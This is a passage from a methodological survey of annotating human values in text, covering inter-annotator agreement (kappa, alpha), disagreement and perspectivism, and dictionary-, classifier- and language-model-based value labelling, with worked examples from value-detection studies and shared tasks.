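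Researchers record two other distinctions that resemble stance. Scharfbillig and colleagues considered marking values as positive or negative, but found in a pilot that marking them as attained or constrained was more informative. This suits political texts, where hardly anyone opposes safety but people disagree about who endangers it. It suits the church example less well, because tradition might count as constrained both there and in a complaint that the government has closed the churches, although the writers have opposite attitudes. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) records valence, which is whether a value supports or opposes an action. If the action is lying to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes it and the friend's well-being supports it. Valence does not show what any particular person thinks of honesty.

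### The nursing-home answer under two designs

The table applies two sets of instructions to the Dutch citizen's answer. Both use the second group's Covid list from the Axies study, so only the instructions differ. The labels are what a careful annotator would plausibly choose; nobody has run this comparison.

| | Narrow design | Broad design |
|---|---|---|
| Text shown | The sentence alone | The sentence and the advice to allow visits |
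| Number of labels | Exactly one | Any number, including none |
| Implied values | Do not count | Count |
| Likely result | Safety and health | Mental health; safety and health; belonging to a group |

The only harm the citizen states is death, so the narrow design favours *safety and health*. A policymaker who counted the labels would then group this citizen with the people who wanted the homes shut for safety. The broad design captures the concern for mental health, but it may also count one concern as three. The design also affects agreement. Under the narrow design, an annotator who noticed that "loneliness" is a keyword for *mental health* would choose that label and disagree completely with a colleague who chose *safety and health*, whereas under the broad design each could mark both values.

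### How Kiesel and colleagues labelled 5,270 arguments

Of these arguments, 5,020 come from an American dataset in which crowd workers argued for and against positions on 71 topics. The other 250 come from African, Chinese and Indian websites. Three crowd workers labelled each argument, answering a yes-or-no question for each of the 54 values. They imagined someone making the argument and being asked why that is good, then decided whether this person might answer with the value, for example that it is good to have a safe country or to be polite. The word "might" allowed workers to label values that an argument only implies. One argument is that South Africa's lockdown was too strict because the economic damage hit the most vulnerable hardest. Its final labels are having a comfortable life, having a stable society and having equality.

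The workers all lived in the United States and had good records on the crowdsourcing platform. Each completed a trial of three tasks, and the team then chose 27 of them to do most of the work. They spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per question. Keyboard shortcuts and a fixed order of values helped them work quickly, but three seconds is little time to consult a definition.

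Agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa and handles any number of annotators. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how hard it is to handle 54 values at once, and report that annotators sometimes confused values despite having descriptions of them. They suggest training future annotators on the arguments that caused the most disagreement.

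A machine needs one reference label, so Kiesel and colleagues had to merge the three answers. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) describes the usual methods as majority vote and discussion among annotators. The team instead used MACE, a program that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. MACE assigned more than ten values to 48 of the arguments, and the team reduced these by hand to between five and seven values per argument.

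### How experts labelled ValuesML

ValuesML contains 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from the manifestos of 70 parties, with 74,231 sentences in all. Its 66 annotators had research experience with values. Their colleagues had already selected news articles that looked value-laden, so the corpus can't be used to estimate how common values are in the news.

The annotators studied a written guide and practised on flashcards with four levels of difficulty. They then all labelled the same speech by the president of the European Commission and discussed the results. In the corpus, they highlighted each passage that expressed a value, usually up to a sentence long, and chose one of Schwartz's 19 values. They also marked the value as attained, constrained or undecided. They could give a passage several values, but in training they were encouraged to find the dominant one in doubtful cases. They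 marked 43,248 passages in total. The leaders of the language groups met weekly to resolve hard cases and added their decisions to the guide.

Alpha was 0.486 for the 19 values and 0.546 after the team merged them into Schwartz's original ten. Merging removes disagreements over which part of a value applies, such as personal or societal security. Alpha rose by only 0.06, so these disagreements were probably not the main problem. Both figures are below 0.667, a commonly cited minimum.

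The 0.486 is almost the same as the 0.49 of Kiesel and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things. Scharfbillig and colleagues compared only passages that two annotators had both marked, with at least half the words in common. Their figure describes how often experts saw the same value in a passage and leaves out passages that only one of them considered value-laden. Kiesel and colleagues' crowd workers had to decide on every value for every argument. Scharfbillig and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agreement was only about 0.10 higher among experts than among non-experts.

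Most texts (82%) had two expert annotators, and 12% had one. When two annotators gave the same passage the same label, the label stood. Otherwise one of 21 curators chose a label, adjusted the passage or discarded it, following the guide and earlier decisions. The published labels are therefore more consistent than alpha suggests, though a curator's decision is still one expert's judgment.

Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024) used this corpus for a public competition in which programs had to identify the values in a text and then determine whether each was attained. Yeste and Rosso (2026) point out in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* that a sentence in this task may express no values, one or many, and that the evidence for them is often implicit.

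### What kappa measures

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 texts and each marks 10 as *mental health*. Five texts get the label from both annotators, five from only the first, five from only the second, and 85 from neither. They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 texts, so raw agreement is 90%.

Most of that agreement comes from the texts that neither of them marked. To see how much would come about by chance, imagine that both had marked 10% of the texts at random. They would both mark a given text with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 82%. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance to 100% that the annotators actually covered. If p is the observed agreement and e the agreement expected by chance,

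kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

The next table keeps raw agreement at 90% and changes only how often the annotators use the label.

| Texts each annotator marks | Texts both mark | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the last row, the annotators never agree that a text expresses mental health, yet a report could accurately give their agreement as 90%.

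This version is Cohen's kappa, for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement, and gives almost the same result in the example, 0.45. Another variant, PABAK, corrects for rare labels by assuming that chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is always 50%. This makes it only raw agreement on a different scale, so it is 0.80 in every row of the table.

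### High agreement and low kappa in Value Kaleidoscope

Sorensen and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to list values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 everyday situations, and trained a smaller model on these lists. In one test, three annotators judged whether each of 698 of the items was relevant to its situation. Pairs of annotators agreed 90.3% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.073.

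Solving the formula for chance agreement, with p = 0.903 and kappa = 0.073, gives about 89.5%, which explains the gap. Chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is that high when people give one of the answers about 94% of the time. Here that answer was presumably "relevant", since GPT-4 had produced the items for these specific situations. At these rates, when one annotator judged an item irrelevant, a second would have agreed only about one time in eight.

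The test is therefore decent evidence that people find most of the items relevant, but it is useless for identifying the few that aren't. The test also covered valence, where raw agreement was lower, at 86.0%, but kappa was higher, at 0.345, because the annotators raised more objections and agreed on them more often.

A larger quality check had the same problem. Individual annotators rated 97% of items as good, and all three rated 91% as good, with a kappa of 0.04. Three people who each approved 97% of the items at random would all approve 0.97³, or 91%, of them, so the unanimous ratings add almost nothing to the individual ones. Sorensen and colleagues regard the 91% as quite high and attribute the low kappa to the skewed data. A better check would mix in values taken from other situations, as the team did when it trained its model to recognise relevance. If annotators reliably rejected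 those, their approval of the rest would be more convincing.

### Finding out why kappa is low

A low kappa can result from a rare label, poor instructions or ambiguous texts. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it helps to find out which applies.

Rarity is the easiest to check, by counting the labels. If each annotator marks only two texts in 100, kappa is 1 when they choose the same two, 0.49 when they share one, and −0.02 when they share none, so a single text can change kappa by about 0.5. In the corpus of Kiesel and colleagues, the value "being neat and tidy" applies to 0.2% of the American arguments, or about ten, so any agreement figure for it would mean little. It helps to label more texts that are likely to contain the value, and to report how many of one annotator's labels the other shares, which is five out of ten in the worked example. Agreement on texts selected this way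 will not carry over to ordinary texts, though, where the value is rarer.

Poor instructions tend to make annotators disagree in consistent ways. If one annotator marks *mental health* three times as often as another, they probably have different thresholds. If they keep swapping the same two values, the definitions probably overlap. The researcher can then rewrite the instructions and see whether agreement improves on new texts. Having the annotators discuss the old texts is a weaker test. The two annotators in Borenstein and colleagues' study settled all their differences by talking, but they may have noticed their slips or one may have given way to the other.

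The ValuesML guide kept improving for almost a year, but agreement within each language group stayed fairly stable, so by then clearer instructions could probably have done little more to raise it. Alpha for the ten values ranged from 0.367 in one language group to 0.696 in another, even though the groups had the same guide and training. Ambiguity in Schwartz's values alone should not have produced such a wide range, so the annotators, the texts or the languages must also have affected agreement.

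When trained annotators disagree about a text, and each rereads it and keeps their label for reasons that fit the instructions, the best explanation is that the text is ambiguous. A useful check is to have each annotator label some texts again a few weeks later. If they contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, they are more likely to be guessing than to hold different views.

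### Marking the words behind a label

The study by Imamovic and colleagues shows how these causes can combine. It concerns evaluative language rather than values, but the task is similar because annotators must also interpret what a speaker only implies. Twenty-four students labelled 22 TED talks, with two students per talk, and a senior researcher labelled 440 of the sentences. The annotators first decided whether a sentence was evaluative and, if it was, chose among affect (the speaker's feelings), judgement (of people) and appreciation (of things). Three openly available language models did the same. The table gives the average alpha.

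| Label | Students with each other | Students with the researcher | Qwen with the researcher | Llama with the researcher | Mistral with the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative or not | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Affect | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Judgement | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Appreciation | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models agreed with the researcher more than the students did on all three categories, but Imamovic and colleagues conclude that neither the students' labels nor the models' are reliable enough to train a classifier. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the team chose the models' prompt by testing three versions against the researcher's labels, though it left the sentences used in those tests out of the comparison. The scores also measure agreement with only one person, so a low score may partly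 reflect her particular readings.

Some of the disagreement looks avoidable. The students were not native speakers of English, and pairs did not discuss their labels. Some students lost track of what the speaker was evaluating. For example, one labelled "a weird 100 years" as a judgement of people, although the speaker was describing the past century. Other disagreements are harder to explain because the students labelled whole sentences, so the team could not tell which words they had reacted to.

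Imamovic and colleagues recommend that annotators mark the exact expression behind each label, and that guidelines state whether implied meanings count. They had avoided this marking themselves because students struggled to decide where an expression begins and ends. Scharfbillig and colleagues dealt with that problem by treating passages as matching if they overlapped by half. This roughly doubled the number of passages they could compare and changed agreement by only about 0.02, compared with requiring an exact match.

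One annotator might mark "killer" in the nursing-home answer and choose *safety and health*, while another marks "loneliness and isolation" and chooses *mental health*. The marked words would show a researcher that the two responded to different parts of the same sentence, which the labels alone would not show. The researcher could then decide whether the instructions should allow both labels.

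## Why careful annotators still disagree

Better instructions and training remove some disagreement between annotators, but a good deal remains. The ValuesML experts had a detailed guide and weekly meetings, and their agreement still fell below the usual minimum. Researchers have traditionally treated the remaining disagreement as error that should be averaged away. Perspectivists treat it as information about how readers differ, which averaging would destroy.

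### Error or perspective

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that the assumption of one correct label per text has long dominated machine learning. There is a good case for this assumption. Every value on a list has a definition, so an annotator whose label contradicts the definition has made a mistake. People do make mistakes when they have 54 values to consider and about three seconds for each. Taking a majority vote reduces these mistakes if they are independent. If each annotator answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of five annotators will be right 84% of the time. The assumption also suits research that aims to learn about the writer. The Dutch citizen who wrote about loneliness cared about something in particular, and a reader who names something else is wrong about that citizen. And anyone who accepts every label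 as a perspective can no longer say that an annotator was careless.

Perspectivists answer that the 84% holds only if there is one right label. If three readers in ten consistently see a different value in a text, adding readers won't change that, and a majority vote will hide it. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right.

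In their study of social media posts, Epstein and colleagues describe a post about an American football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One annotator commented that it is important to thank the people who inspire us, which the team interprets as a sign that the annotator saw caring and dependability in the post. Another commented that the post is about the player's success, which points to achievement. Both readings fit the post and the definitions, so a vote would discard one of them only because fewer people shared it.

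In other labelling tasks, knowing who labelled a text does seem to help predict the label, which it should not do if disagreement is random error. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement between pairs was low (kappa 0.31 to 0.41), and the annotators had different habits. One chose "neutral" most often, and another chose "contradiction". In the case study of *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or consistently differed. *Who and What?* (2026) attributes much of the variation to individual reactions to particular texts, more than to the annotators' characteristics or to the texts alone. Knowing an annotator's age or gender may therefore do little to help predict their labels.

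Consistency rules out only random error. An annotator who has misunderstood the definition of humility will probably make the same mistake in every text. To support perspectivism, researchers need consistent labels that the annotators can also defend from the text and the definition.

### What 1,079 people saw in the same posts

Epstein and colleagues collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to screen the posts so that the sample would include enough examples of rarer values. Then 1,079 people rated 5,211 of the posts for how strongly they expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values, on a scale from 0 to 6. Each person rated 30 posts, and a typical post had six raters.

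The raters first practised on four invented posts, each written to express particular values, and could not continue until they had chosen the right answers. They then took a qualifying test with four posts that clearly did or did not express self-directed action or face. Anyone with fewer than two correct answers had to leave. The test was lenient, because if each post amounted to a yes-or-no question, someone who guessed would pass 69% of the time. Some of the later disagreement could therefore come from people who had not understood the values.

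The rating procedure may also have increased disagreement. To save time, raters first judged broad groups of values and saw the narrower values in a group only if they had marked that group as present. Answering "no" for a group set the ratings for all its values to zero, so two raters who disagreed about the group could differ on every value in it.

To measure agreement between two people, the team ranked the 19 values in each post by each person's ratings and compared the two rankings. The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over posts. A correlation of 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

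| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, working from instructions alone | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other people who rated the post | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after further training | 0.294 |
| Predictions fitted to the individual | 0.334 |

To train GPT-4o further, the team chose 600 posts on which people agreed relatively well and used the average ratings, rounded to whole numbers, as reference labels. Afterwards, GPT-4o agreed with a person about as well as the average of eight or more other people did. It had no information about the person whose ratings it was predicting.

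### Twenty-five questions about the reader

The last row of the table adds such information. Every participant answered the same 25 calibration questions, each about how much a given post reflects a certain value. One question was how much a post about "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects novelty, and another was how much it reflects hedonism.

Epstein and colleagues chose the questions to bring out differences between people. In a preliminary study, 51 participants rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which gave 570 combinations of a post and a value. For each combination, the team subtracted the average rating from each person's rating, leaving only the differences between people. It then used principal component analysis to find patterns in these differences. One pattern might be that people who see tradition in a Christmas post also see caring in it. The 25 strongest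 patterns accounted for 86% of the variation, and the team turned the most extreme combination in each into a question. Even with random ratings, the top 25 would account for at least half of the variation, because 51 people can produce at most 50 patterns, but 86% is well above half.

A person's 25 answers then went into a set of random forests, one for each value. A random forest is a prediction method that averages many simple decision trees. Each forest also received the trained GPT-4o's ratings for the post, which usually influenced its prediction most. The forest then adjusted for the reader, for instance by predicting a higher rating for caring if that person had seen caring in similar posts.

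The team chose questions that divided people and did not try to cover every value, so the questionnaire has gaps. For example, it has no question about humility, yet the fitted predictions moved furthest from the consensus on humility, by 0.77 points on average. Those adjustments must rely on people's answers about other values.

### How to read the correlations

An average correlation of 0.201 may understate how much the annotators agree, because rank correlation can be low when most ratings are zero, even if people agree on most of them. Suppose two people each rate one value 1 and the rest 0, but choose different values. They agree on 17 of the 19 ratings, yet their rank correlation is −0.06. If both rate every value 0, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined, so the team had to leave such cases out. Epstein and colleagues therefore call the measure very conservative and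 advise using it only for comparisons.

Comparisons between people and machines are not entirely even, though, because fractional predictions, which a random forest can produce, earn partial credit that people who mark a single value can't get. Suppose one person sees only achievement in a post. A second person who sees only tradition scores −0.06 for agreement with the first, while a machine that gives all 19 values slightly different scores and ranks achievement second gets 0.34.

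A machine's correlation with a person can exceed the 0.201 between two people, even if all disagreement between people is error. If every rater reports the same underlying ratings plus independent noise, then in standard measurement theory a person's correlation with the noise-free average is the square root of the correlation between two people, here √0.201, or about 0.45. The formula fits this rank measure only roughly, but a good estimate of the consensus should still agree with people better than they agree with each other, because it has less noise of its own.

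The better evidence for perspectivism is therefore the step from 0.294 to 0.334, where the predictions start to use information about the individual. Even this gain of 0.04 may not come entirely from the 25 questionnaire answers. The forests were trained on ratings of 3,000 posts and GPT-4o on only 600, and Epstein and colleagues do not report how the forests perform without the questionnaire. They also tested on new posts but not on new people, so the forests had already been trained on other ratings by the same participants. A questionnaire like this is mainly useful for people who have no ratings in the training data, and it's unclear how well it would work for them.

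The same caution applies to a second comparison. The trained GPT-4o was on average 0.763 points away from the consensus rating, while individuals were 1.113 points away. The machine's smaller error doesn't show that it reads better. If two people rate a post 6 for humility and two rate it 0, the average is 3, and a machine that always predicts the average has no error. Each person is 4 points away from the average of the other three, but the machine's rating matches none of the four people's ratings. The team also measured the two errors slightly differently, comparing the machine with the rounded average of all raters and each person with the unrounded average of the others.

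### Humility, caring and personal security

People differed most over caring and humility. For both values, a person's rating was on average 1.62 points away from the average of the others' ratings. The smallest average distance was 0.41, for personal security. Epstein and colleagues list personal security among the values people agreed on most, but it was also the rarest, with an average rating of only 0.21 in posts that the screening had not picked out for it.

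A rare value produces small distances between raters even if they don't agree about it. If each rater gave personal security a 4 in one post out of 20, chosen at random, and a 0 in the rest, the average rating would be 0.2 and the average distance would be 0.38, close to the real figure. So the low figure is compatible with almost no agreement, much as raw agreement on a rare label can be high while kappa is near zero.

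The evidence of a shared understanding is better for the preservation of nature than for humility. People gave an average rating of 3.08 to posts that GPT-4o had picked out for preservation of nature, and 0.47 to other posts. For humility, both averages were moderate, at 1.43 and 1.35, and too close to count as a difference.

For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value themselves predicted how much of it they saw in posts. These were dominance, resources, achievement, stimulation, personal and societal security, and both parts of self-direction. The researchers suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. Some people's habit of using high numbers on every scale is probably not the whole explanation, because it should affect all 19 values. Projection may explain why an ambitious reader sees achievement in a football story, but not why readers differed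 most over humility, caring and dependability, which are not among the eight.

### Five students and fifty reasons

If people's own values explain only some of the differences, their other reactions to a text might explain more. *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 reasons that residents gave in the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. Five computer science students labelled each reason's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic (the "SEAT" of the title). They also labelled its values, using Kiesel and colleagues' list of 54 values, grouped into 20 categories.

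| What the students labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Topic | 0.514 |
| Argument | 0.245 |
| Sentiment | 0.17 |
| Values | 0.014 |
| Emotion | 0.004 |

The figures are kappas, except the one for argument, which measures how well the passages the students marked overlapped. The students agreed fairly well about the topic and hardly at all about the values. This fits the earlier suspicion that high agreement on a value such as *landscape preservation* is partly agreement about the topic. The instructions probably also lowered agreement, since they reminded the students that their judgements were subjective and should reflect their own perspectives. This is reasonable for studying perspectives, but it gives people little reason to follow the definitions closely.

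The team then used a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to predict each student's value labels. When given no information about the student, the model had an average F1 score of 0.217. The next table shows the published scores, averaged over the five students.

| Labels the model received | For the text in question only | With nine similar texts as examples |
|---|---|---|
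| One of the four kinds | 0.18 to 0.26 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| All four kinds | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Knowing how a student had labelled a text's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic hardly helped the model predict which values that student saw in it. Predictions clearly improved only when the model also received examples of other texts with the student's labels, including the value labels. The value labels can't be the whole explanation, because prompts with only one of the other four kinds of label also included them and did little better than the baseline. But Dobrinoiu and colleagues did not test examples with value labels alone, or with a different student's labels, so it is hard to say whether the model learned how a particular student reads or just what a typical answer looks like.

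The best score, 0.444, was for the student who knew most about value theory. Inexperience may therefore explain some of the unpredictability in the other students' labels, which would favour the traditional view, but one student is very little evidence.

### Predicting which arguments will divide annotators

A researcher may not need to know how each person reads a text if a machine can flag the texts that people will read differently. *Will Annotators Disagree?* tests two ways to flag such texts on a larger version of the argument collection by Kiesel and colleagues. The team used the four crowd workers whose labels overlapped most and the eight most common values. An argument counted as subjective for a value if at least one of the four workers differed from the others.

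The first method trains a machine to imitate each annotator and flags an argument when the imitations differ. It reached F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.36. The second method trains a machine directly on whether the annotators disagreed, and it reached 0.65 to 0.80. Random guessing scored 0.51. The first method probably does badly because the imitations are poor, so many of the differences between them are the machine's mistakes.

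The gap between the two methods may be smaller than it looks, because they did not work under the same conditions. The team balanced the data only for the direct method, by paraphrasing arguments of the rarer kind. The definition of "subjective" is also very broad. An argument counts as subjective even if three annotators read it the same way and the fourth presses the wrong key.

The flag is therefore more useful for choosing which arguments to recheck than for concluding that several readings are valid. The paper suggests collecting more labels for flagged arguments, or having a moderator ask the participant what they meant. In the Dutch consultation, a short follow-up question about the nursing homes could have settled whether the citizen was worried about deaths, distress or both.

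### Grouping labels by the values behind them

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, start from the idea that people often disagree because they judge from different values. Their tasks mostly involve judging things like whether a conversation is safe or whether a consideration supports an action, rather than which value a text expresses. For example, concern for a boyfriend's welfare may be a reason to wake him when he sleeps too long, and respect for his autonomy may be a reason not to.

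Their method sorts labels into groups that share a value. It can group them by the reason an annotator gave, by a category from Schwartz's list, or by the annotator's background, such as age and ethnicity. The first two ways allow one person's labels to fall into different groups, such as security for one text and freedom for another. Each group gets its own vector, which the program adds to the text's vector before predicting the label. Training also penalises the program when its predicted share of each label differs from the real share within a group. The aim is to calibrate the program for every group, so that if it gives a 70% chance of "unsafe" to a set of cases from one group, about 70% of them have that label.

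The method scored 0.76 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on 990 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 60 people. A program trained only on majority labels scored 0.66. With random groups, the method scored 0.68, so dividing the labels into groups does not by itself explain the improvement. But the groups were demographic, and the researchers describe these as stand-ins for values.

Parappan and Henao also report that applying Schwartz's categories to the duties and rights collected by Sorensen and colleagues reduces disagreement within groups by 98% or 99%. This is weak evidence about human readers, because the "disagreement" in that collection comes from GPT-4 listing considerations for and against an action. With about seven labels per situation and ten categories, many groups will also contain only one label, so there can be no disagreement within them.

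The figures for the safety ratings have the same weakness. Grouping raters by gender removed only 2% of the disagreement. Adding ethnicity, age, country and education raised this to 51%, but these attributes allow 120 combinations for 60 raters. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the 51% is due to the attributes rather than to splitting the raters into small groups.

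The method also requires the relevant value group as an input when it makes a prediction. It can estimate how someone who judges a text on the basis of security would label it, but it can't determine whether a particular reader is judging on that basis. It would suit an application that asks users for their reasons. When the texts are unlabelled and the readers are unknown, it gives a range of possible labels but no way to choose among them.

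### When to keep several labels

Whether to keep several labels depends on why the annotators differ and what the labels are for. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes annotators' errors from two properties of texts. An ambiguous text lacks information that a reader needs to interpret it. A polyphonic text allows more than one valid judgement, even if its meaning is clear. Its example of a polyphonic text is "I hate boomers", which everyone understands but not everyone considers hate speech. None of the 64 papers it surveyed explicitly tested whether a machine can tell the two properties apart, so for now people have to do it.

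A practical rule is to keep several labels only if the annotators have seen the same context, have reread the text, and can each defend their label using the text's wording and the value's definition. The labels for the football post would probably meet these conditions. If an annotator withdraws a label on rereading, it was a slip and the researcher should correct it. If annotators give the same reason but choose different values, the problem is probably in the definitions.

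Adding annotators cannot settle a disagreement caused by missing information. Whether the nursing-home answer expresses benevolence or universalism, for example, depends on whom the citizen had in mind. The researcher should look for context or ask the citizen. If neither is possible, the researcher should record one label, mark it as uncertain and list the alternatives, because a three-to-two split between annotators doesn't measure how strongly the citizen held each value.

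Even when several readings are valid, a researcher may need one label, for instance to count how many citizens mention mental health. It is then best to decide in advance how to choose that label, and to publish each annotator's label as well. A social media feed that selects posts by how each user will perceive them doesn't need a single label and should preserve the differences between readers.

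Keeping several labels also requires enough annotators for each text. If 30% of readers would see a second value in a text, three annotators will all miss it 34% of the time, and six will all miss it 12% of the time. Since six labels for every text are expensive, a project could start with three and collect more only where annotators disagree or a machine predicts that people will. It should also collect more labels for a random sample of the unanimous texts, to estimate how often the first three annotators missed a value.

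## Labelling values by machine

One person working at the speed of Kiesel and colleagues' crowd workers would need over 4,400 hours to label all 100,000 explanations from the Dutch Covid consultation once. Researchers therefore leave most of the labelling to machines, by counting words from a list, training a program on texts that people have labelled, or telling a language model what to look for. The sentence "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona" is a useful test for all three methods because it doesn't name a value.

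### Counting words from a dictionary

A value dictionary lists words for each value, and a program counts how often those words occur in a text. *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, 2020) presented more than 1,000 terms for Schwartz's ten values, whereas a 2008 list had three words per value. The team refined and tested the new dictionary on Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters by 182,197 people. For seven of the ten values, the dictionary's scores correlated with people's own questionnaire answers at between 0.1 and 0.4, which accounts for 1% to 16% of the differences between people. These figures concern what writers value in general, so they don't show how often the dictionary would label a single text correctly.

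The average person in that collection had written about 2,900 words, so some of the misleading words may cancel out, but the Dutch citizen wrote only nine. If the dictionary doesn't contain "loneliness", "isolation" or "killer", the answer gets no value. If it lists "killer" under security, the answer counts towards security, and so does an answer from someone who wants the homes kept shut because the virus is a killer.

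A researcher can improve the labels by adding words specific to the debate. A dictionary built from the second Axies group's keywords for *mental health*, which include "loneliness", would label the citizen's answer correctly. But it would also give that label to "All this talk of loneliness is exaggerated" and miss "My father has had no company since March".

Adding more words to the dictionary will not solve this, because the same word can express different values. Scharfbillig and colleagues give the examples of "party" and of "freedom of" versus "freedom to", and point out that weighting the words still ties each one to fixed values. Set phrases can also produce wrong labels. Milkova, Rudnev and Okolskaya (2023), in *Detecting value-expressive text posts in Russian social media*, warn that much of what people post consists of stereotyped expressions rather than authentic statements of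 their values. A holiday greeting that wishes everyone health and peace would be labelled as expressing security, whatever its sender cares about. The advantage of a dictionary is that anyone can see which word produced a label, which is harder with the other two methods.

### Training a classifier

A classifier learns from labelled texts which kinds of text get which value. Most recent ones start from a language model that turns a text into a vector, as Sentence-BERT does in Axies. If h is the vector of a text, the classifier calculates a probability for each value v:

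p(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a row of weights and b is a single number, and each value has its own w and b. Training adjusts these, and usually the language model too, to make a penalty as small as possible. The penalty is −log p(v) if the annotators gave the text the value v, and −log(1 − p(v)) if they did not. For a text that has the value, the penalty is 0.11 when the probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes get a much larger penalty. The classifier assigns every value whose probability reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

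A classifier learns from labelled examples, so nobody has to list any words. If annotators had labelled a few hundred Covid answers about loneliness as *mental health*, a classifier trained on them would probably give the nursing-home answer the same label. It might also give that label to the sentence about the father without company, because that sentence is close in meaning and so gets a similar vector.

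A classifier can assign only the values in its training data, so one trained on Schwartz's 19 values could not label the nursing-home answer as *mental health*. It also reproduces the annotators' habits, including the bad ones. And it may learn the topic instead of the value. If nearly every training text about nursing homes had the label *mental health*, the classifier could give that label to a text whose writer wants the homes to stay shut.

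### Instructing a language model

The third method, prompting a language model, needs no labelled examples. The prompt contains the value list, the text and the answer format, and can include definitions or a few worked examples. For the nursing-home answer, it could give the defining goal of *mental health* and mention that the citizen wanted to allow visits. The model was trained on a lot of text about what isolation does to people, so it can connect loneliness with emotional well-being even if nobody has labelled such a sentence for it. Adding a value to the list takes one line, whereas a classifier would need new labels.

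It is difficult to control how readily a language model finds values in text. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) collected morals that people had drawn from stories and used two language models to identify which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. GPT-4o found no value in 35.9% of the morals, while Google's Gemini found none in 4.8%, so an estimate of how often people express values would depend heavily on which model was used. Researchers can adjust a classifier's threshold until its results match those of human annotators. A model that only returns a list of values has no threshold to adjust, so they have to reword the prompt, which may not work.

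In the same study, both models found values in at least 97% of the morals that GPT-4o wrote. Values in machine-written text thus seem easy for machines to recognise. Testing a labeller on examples invented by a language model would probably make it look better than it is.

A model that assigns labels freely might give the nursing-home answer three defensible ones, but if it labels every answer as freely, nearly every value will seem to matter to nearly everyone.

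### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of a program's decisions that match the reference labels, is a misleading score for rare values. Suppose annotators have labelled 1,000 sentences, and 10 of them express tradition. A program that never assigns tradition is 99% accurate for that value. A program that assigns it to 20 sentences and is right about 6 of them is only 98.2% accurate, even though it finds most of the sentences that express tradition.

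| | Security | Tradition, never assigned | Tradition, assigned 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned correctly | 140 | 0 | 6 |
| Assigned wrongly | 60 | 0 | 14 |
| Missed | 60 | 10 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 99% | 98.2% |
| Precision | 0.70 | undefined | 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 |

The program that never assigns tradition has the highest accuracy in the table, although it is useless for finding tradition. Precision and recall show the problem. Precision is the share of the assigned labels that are correct, here 6 out of 20. Recall is the share of the sentences with the value that the program found, here 6 out of 10. F1 combines the two:

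F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a program can't get a good score by labelling everything or by labelling only the safest cases. If a program never assigns a value that does occur, researchers set that value's F1 to 0.

Researchers usually average F1 over all values and call the result macro-F1. A program that scores 0.70 on security and 0 on tradition has a macro-F1 of 0.35, although 200 of the 210 labels concern security. Macro-F1 is the right average for someone who wants to know about every value on the list, but someone who only needs to count security can ignore it.

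Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it assign more labels, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. The best threshold for rare values is often far below 0.5, because a classifier trained on so few examples of them rarely gives them a high probability.

### The shared tasks of 2023 and 2024

In a shared task, competing teams train programs on the same labelled texts, and the organisers score the programs on texts whose labels the teams have not seen. The 2023 task used an extended version of Kiesel and colleagues' argument collection. *Task 4. ValueEval* (Kiesel, 2023) reports that 39 teams took part and that 35 of them mostly used transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The winning team combined several transformers and reached an F1 of 0.56. A single fine-tuned transformer came second with 0.55.

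Kiesel also calculated the average using the best submission for each value, and it rose only to 0.59. The teams therefore seem to have struggled with the same values, since the average would have risen more if they had struggled with different ones. The labels also limit how high a score can go. The crowd workers who produced them agreed only moderately, so even a very good reader would contradict the labels fairly often.

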